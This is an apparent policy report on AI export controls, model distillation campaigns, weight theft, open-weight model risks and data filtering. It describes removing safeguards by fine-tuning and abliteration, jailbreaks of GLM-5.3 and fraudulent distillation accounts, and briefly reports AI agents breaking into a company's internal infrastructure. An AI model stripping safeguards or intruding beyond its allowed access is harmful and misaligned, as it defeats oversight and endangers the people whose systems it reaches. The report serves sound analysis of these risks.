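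The signatories promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It therefore doesn't oblige anyone to refuse a sale to China. Its value will depend on whether the working groups lead to common licensing rules or a shared list of suspected smugglers.

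The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline*, 2026). *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the initiative's aim as drawing a political and material perimeter. Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was a founder, but eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

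Countries outside the favoured groups tend to see the controls as a way of deciding who may develop AI. The Diffusion Rule gave only ten of the EU's 27 members unrestricted access to chips, and the European Commission objected that the whole EU should have it. China says the controls abuse national security to hold back its development. Under the November rule, an American-owned data centre in Brazil can import chips without a licence if the seller files reports, but a Brazilian-owned one has to apply for a licence.

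Washington has a practical reason to treat American companies differently, since it can prosecute them more easily than foreign ones. But this means a country can host the machines and supply the electricity while Americans decide who uses them. A fairer rule would offer any company the same exemption if it accepted the same inspections and reporting requirements. That would also serve the purpose of the controls, since a Malaysian data centre owner who could lose the exemption would have a reason to report a suspicious customer. BIS instead threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The threat may make governments police their ports more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to buy Chinese chips as soon as those are good enough.

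## Copying closed models by distillation and theft

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can save much of the computing needed for training by copying a model that an American company has already trained. It can distil that model by training its own on the model's answers, or steal the file that holds the model's weights. American companies reported rapidly growing distillation during 2026. Few leaks of weights are publicly known.

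### How distillation works

The developer first writes a large number of questions and tasks, usually in areas where the stronger model (the teacher) does especially well. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the teacher's answers one word at a time. At each word the training software calculates

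loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next word)

and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. A student that gave the teacher's word a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.5. After many millions of adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error.

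Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Reasoning transfers well if the larger model writes out its steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with its larger R1 model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without a larger model's examples.

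Knowledge of facts transfers less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked these models' answers, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its accuracy, and they improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a White House memorandum of April 2026 similarly states that distilled models may only appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks.

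Distillation can produce a copy without the original model's safeguards. The student never receives a closed model's filters, which stay on the developer's machines. The teacher's tendency to refuse can transfer if the training data includes refusals, but a distiller has good reason to delete these as failed answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that distillation can help a student reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Blocking only the dangerous questions would therefore not be enough.

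### The campaigns that American companies reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each to pass as a busy customer. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

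According to *28.8 Million Queries* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had sent about 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts since April. By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
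| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, so not all of the 190 million were new training examples. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage and thought a Chinese model was doing the work.

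Eleven days before Anthropic's first announcement, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, The News reported.

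Unlike the other accounts, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts by private companies and researchers around the world and does not single out Chinese ones. In one campaign, someone sent over 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the model's detailed reasoning.

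### China's reply and the doubts about distillation

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, StepFun and five of those in the table, of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew of it.

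China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry's description of the technique is fair, but in Xinhua's account the spokesperson did not address the fake accounts. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier accusation by writing in *Nature* that they had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's answers, although web pages in the training data contained some.

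Whether distillation explains much of China's progress is harder to settle. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, argued in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February account were too few to matter much to DeepSeek. R1's development is also some evidence against a large role for distillation. An early version learned to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% without worked solutions from a teacher model.

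The later figures weaken Lambert's argument. In an experiment, DeepSeek greatly improved a model with only 800,000 examples. By comparison, 150,000 exchanges might be a modest help, but the 12.1 million that Anthropic counted in July would be about 15 times as many as that training set contained. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much a model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

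The American evidence has other weaknesses. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, has long supported chip controls, and has published counts without the underlying records. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Even if the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, both releases came after the period they gave.

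The best evidence that distillation matters may be a delay at Z.AI after American companies made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But that explanation comes from one anonymous source, and on 23 November Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size because of a new design. Distillation is probably a shortcut for these companies, but the published evidence does not support the claim that it is the core of their work.

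### What the countermeasures cost other users

The simplest response is to find and close the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar requests in a few valuable areas, and for links between accounts such as shared payment methods. It has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which distillers often imitated. It can also ask the holders of suspicious accounts for proof of identity and ban those who don't provide it.

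Even an accurate detector flags many honest customers, because they greatly outnumber the distillers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95% of the distillers and 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag about 23,750 distillers and 50,000 honest customers. A student whose account is suspended during a project may have no quick way to appeal, and a dissident may have good reasons not to provide a passport as proof of identity.

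Companies can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Claude, for example, now shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. This also makes work harder for researchers who study how models reason, including those who check whether the reasoning mentions the possibility of being tested.

The three agencies' more troubling recommendation is that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise mentions defences that can degrade a student model's performance. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Safety evaluators are especially likely to be wrongly suspected because, like distillers, they send thousands of similar questions on a narrow subject. A government institute that tested a model through an ordinary account, without telling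 the developer, might receive altered answers and publish a misleading result. Developers could avoid this by giving recognised evaluators registered accounts, but an institute using one could not test the model as an ordinary customer sees it.

Distillers who meet resistance at one company can move to another. Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Claude Fable 5, but when the safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. (The US agencies say that Moonshot obtained a significant amount of Fable 5 data for its Kimi K3 model despite the safeguards.) Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and authorities.

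When companies share signals, a banned customer finds it harder to start again with another company, even if the ban was a mistake. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may also worry about antitrust law. Senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption limited to security information would be easier to defend than a general one, which companies could use to coordinate prices or shut out smaller rivals.

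### Proposals in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS. The bill would have the government assess foreign distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers generally need a licence to serve. The White House issued a memorandum on the subject a day after the vote, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

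Other bills followed:

- In July, four members of Congress introduced a bill to let AI companies and security researchers share information about threats, including distillation (Senator Adam Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)).
- In August, senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act, which aims to deter foreign distillers (Senator Bill Hagerty's office's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026)).
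- In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST, the standards agency, help counter distillation, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass the April bill, which had still not become law.

The most useful criticism of the House bill comes from the Center for Data Innovation (2026), which wants a law and thinks existing statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak for campaigns on this scale. It objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly and relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. A company writes those terms and can change them. If they forbid customers to train any other model on its answers, a foreign university group that distils a small model for a study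 could fall under the same definition as Alibaba. The law would do less harm if it covered only extraction that involves fraud, such as false identities or stolen credentials, and exceeds a minimum scale.

Sanctions may not achieve much either. The Center for Data Innovation warns that developers with state backing may accept them and keep copying models. Several of the accused companies already have trouble buying American chips, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so new sanctions would take less away from them.

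### RAND's five security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities without having to query it first. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, provides the standard scale for protection against such theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

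| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
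| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them and monitoring those people. It judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section takes up 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in less than two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying it takes more than seven days, which gives the security staff time to notice. The limit has to leave room for the model's answers to customers, which take up far less space.

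Companies have said only roughly how well they protect their models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security, including limits on outgoing data, against criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing. It did not claim to protect against the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. This roughly matches SL3, except that it falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised that year, uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could help people make biological weapons and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but these recommendations do not show that Google had reached either level. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its own security requirements and does not place them on the scale.

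Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, concluded in April 2025 that Chinese spies could threaten every leading American AI data centre. They relied partly on anonymous interviews, so readers can't check many of the details. Companies have good reason not to publish their defences, but government inspectors could examine those defences confidentially, much as they do at nuclear plants.

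The levels may also need revision, because RAND measured attackers mainly by people and money, and AI lets attackers do more with both. Anthropic found in 2026 that individuals were running multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Security that could stop an attacker spending $10,000 in 2024 may not stop one spending the same amount today. The developer's own models can also be a threat. OpenAI said that in the July incident, its agents broke into parts of the company's internal research infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face.

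### Known leaks of weights, code and methods

In the best-known leak of weights, in March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA models on a public forum about a week after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases, someone outside the company already had a legitimate copy, so the leak did not require an attack on the developer's computers. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview are not known to have obtained its weights.

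No foreign government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. This is only weak evidence of safety, because spies would try to leave no trace and a victim might not disclose a theft.

More is known about the theft of methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while pursuing business with companies in China. In early 2023 an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology, though not its models. The breach became public in mid-2024, and two months later nobody outside OpenAI could say how useful the details had been.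 In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in a public software package.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. An engineer can remember an important idea and take it to a new employer, and a limit on outgoing data won't stop a few pages of notes. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model is worth as much to a rival as doubling its supply of chips. Secrecy also hurts safety, because outside researchers can't check a training method they aren't allowed to see.

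### How the two routes compare

Theft gives the thief the whole model at once, including abilities that no distiller thought to ask about. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a comparable one, so even a well-funded criminal group could use it. Distillation is mainly open to companies that already have a capable student model and the chips to train it further. It takes weeks or months and copies only part of the teacher's ability. However, a distiller can start on each new model as soon as it goes on sale, while a stolen model gradually becomes outdated.

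A developer can keep a model's weights on a few secure machines, but paying customers still see the model's answers and can use them to train another model. Keeping the model off general sale protects better against distillation, though it also shuts out most defenders. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

Copying a model's weights without permission is a crime in most countries, whereas distillation through a paid account may be only a breach of contract. But governments may still not hear about a theft. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion, which became public only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The five-day reporting deadline in the EU's code of practice now covers stolen weights. California's SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft has led to death or injury,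 and by then the thief may have made many copies.

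## Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without having to steal them. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, and the best of them matched American models only four to seven months older on hacking tests. Distillation is probably part of the reason the gap is so small. How long defenders have to prepare for a new capability depends largely on when open-weight models with that capability are released.

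### Why nobody can recall a released model

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched in August 2026, has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It would fit on a single server with eight H200 chips if compressed to the format in which CAISI tested its predecessor. Anyone who downloads the file can pass it on, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

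People also modify models, rename them and build them into other products. A report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compares this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Officials could physically locate Huawei's radios, but a modified model keeps the original's training and may come with no disclosure of where it came from.

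The developer also can't see how people use the model, because a copy on a private computer sends no data back. The developer therefore can't spot an attack in progress or close the attacker's account.

The third loss is the model's safeguards, which an attacker can remove by briefly training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Brief training is enough because safety training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer could undo the existing techniques for making models resist such tampering. Another method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removes it from the weights. The House report estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

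Attackers often don't need to go even that far. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help in any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

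### From R1 to GLM-5.3

DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, was the turning point. DeepSeek published its weights on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI had released the full version of its reasoning model, o1, only the month before. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

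R1 mattered less in practice than the alarm suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, although they were contributing to a rapid rise in global use of Chinese models.

The models of 2026 are more useful. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out in April, GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the programming work that produces Anthropic's revenue. According to the House report, American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and much of that use is hard to trace.

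Hacking ability rose fastest. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, scoring how far they get in turning each flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's evaluation, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. About a month later, Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to a joint assessment by CAISI and its British counterpart.

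GLM-5.3 then roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this test. In Anthropic's own runs, it completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Those rates are too close to tell apart. Z.ai published the weights about 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had forecast that many other companies would take eight to fourteen months to develop comparable models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a cheaper rival, but CAISI's separate tests support the general finding, placing GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in hacking.

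Even people who keep their software up to date are at risk. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in their code some time before they ship it, and attackers can now use that interval. At least one serious attack has also used an open model. In late September and early October, an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House report cites.

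### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, an evaluator looks for the date on which a closed model first performed as well as the open one does now. Since no single test covers everything, CAISI combines many with a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. In its April 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

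The average combines subjects with very different gaps. V4 Pro scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, and it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on graduate-level science questions. The gap was wider on CAISI's main hacking test, at 32% to 71%, and on a private test of converting programs from one language to another, at 44% to 78%. Mathematics and science tests may understate the gap because the best models already answer almost every question correctly.

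Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index. The table below shows its figures and those of the two safety institutes. Where CAISI named a comparable closed model but gave no lag, the lag shown is the number of months between the two models' release dates.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 |
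| Epoch AI | Best models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best models, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |

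The British figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. Open models lagged by four or five months on the short tasks and closer to seven on the networks, which require a model to sustain a long attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used few networks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them.

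Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier depend heavily on who chooses the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers cannot train on. For GLM-5.2, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months from a commercial index, while CAISI's comparison implies six.

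Converting a gap in points into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI equates its average gap of 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, twice the lag Epoch reports. The same gain in ability can take four months when progress is fast and eight when it is slow. All these comparisons also leave out anything the American companies have built but not yet shown to anyone.

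Evaluators don't agree on the trend either. AISI measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has since narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from three months to four, and *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI's chart showed open models falling further behind over time. The low estimates matter most for planning, because a bank loses little by preparing early for a new hacking ability but will be unprepared if it expects seven months and gets four.

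### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Since users can undo a model's refusals, researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known attempt, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers related to possible weapons work. Software then flagged every training document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. One version of the filter removed all of these. A gentler version used a small classifier to check flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

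The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and tested them on questions about harmless knowledge that overlaps with what a weapons maker would need. The filtered models did badly on these questions but matched the unfiltered models on other tests. They also resisted being taught the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as the earlier safeguards withstood.

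It is still not very much computing. By the formula from the first section, the attack took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which one H200 could perform in about nine hours at the speed assumed in the section on chips. Attacking a larger model costs more, in proportion to the parameters it uses. The text may be harder to get than the chip, since 300 million tokens is the equivalent of well over a thousand novels, on a subject where much of the most dangerous material is unpublished. So filtering would probably defeat an amateur, and it would slow a well-funded laboratory only a little.

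A user can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in the question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text helped against this, but no combination of defences they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

Later work tries to make relearning harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter out individual tokens, so they can keep the rest of a document. They tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in the larger ones, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That is encouraging because frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

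In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add an active step to filtering. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next word of a text more probable. Glarou and Jaggi periodically reversed this adjustment for medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to normal. Stronger suppression also does some damage to knowledge the model is supposed to have, though the trade-off improved in larger models.

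Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained it on some of those genomes and improved several of the abilities that the omission was meant to limit. The protein study therefore trains models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measures how much work it takes to restore the lost abilities in each. Developers could use the results to estimate how much protection filtering would give a model before they release it.

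These defences are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in which each research group chooses its own attacks and measures. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

Hacking is the hardest ability to remove by filtering training data. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour, and the skills for attacking software are largely the same as those for writing and repairing it. The ability also need not come from the text a developer would filter. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to later training, in which the model practised tasks and learned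 from the results. Z.ai says the hacking skills grew faster than it expected. A developer could leave out the tasks that build these skills, but customers who want a model to find faults in their own code would then get a worse one.

### What falling costs do to controls

Suppose that every developer kept its weights secret and safe. Others would still reach the same capability in time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training. If the cost falls by a constant factor each year, then

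years needed = log(starting cost ÷ final cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

A capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3) if its cost fell threefold each year, or in three years if it fell tenfold each year.

Published estimates are closer to the first rate. Ho and colleagues' figure of tenfold every two years is about 3.2-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), written mostly by Epoch AI researchers, estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Epoch has also estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year.

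| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3.2-fold | 6.0 |
| Algorithms only, halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 6.6 |
| Algorithms only, range | 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold | 11.6 to 4.2 |
| Algorithms and cheaper chips | 3.7-fold | 5.3 |

The estimate of algorithmic progress uses models released up to 2023, and progress may have sped up since. On Epoch's index, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148, and the American model GPT-5, released less than six months earlier in August 2025, scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. This comparison exaggerates the trend. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kimi's developer may have saved compute by distilling American models.

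The same arithmetic shows how long a control delays a developer. If chip restrictions triple a developer's costs, and costs fall 3.7-fold a year, its costs return to their original level after log 3 ÷ log 3.7 ≈ 0.84 years, or about ten months. Keeping the capability from everyone permanently would require monitoring ever smaller computing clusters. At $30,000 a chip, a million dollars buys 33 chips, which fit in a few servers in the back room of an office.

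An open-weight release removes this wait, because users pay only to run the model, which is cheap. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid 28 cents a task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Users also don't need a data centre for long. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less.

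### Non-proliferation or resilience

The best-known case for restricting dangerous models is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a national strategy of deterring rival states, staying competitive and preventing proliferation. To prevent proliferation, governments would track advanced chips, help companies protect their model weights and expect safeguards against misuse. The aim is to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids. On this view, a few years of delay matters a great deal because one successful attack could kill very many people.

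In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that non-proliferation must either fail or become steadily more intrusive, because the cost of building a model with a given capability keeps falling. She says governments should instead expect each dangerous capability to spread and use the time before it does to prepare. For biology, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving the detection of outbreaks. For hacking, it means repairing software before attackers get the tools to exploit it.

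In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that non-proliferation can itself make society fragile, because it leaves everyone dependent on the security of a few companies.

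Open models can help defenders. After commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion, GLM-5.2 helped its staff do in hours what would usually take days. The company advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, though it says its experience is no argument against safeguards on commercial models. Nobody else can withdraw or alter a model that a customer has downloaded, which matters to any foreign customer who lost access to Mythos in June. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

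Open weights also free governments from having to ask the developer for access, which has been a problem with closed models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without asking Z.ai or Beijing. Any safety institute with a few suitable servers could do the same. But it would learn what the model can do only when everyone else does, too late for its findings to affect the release.

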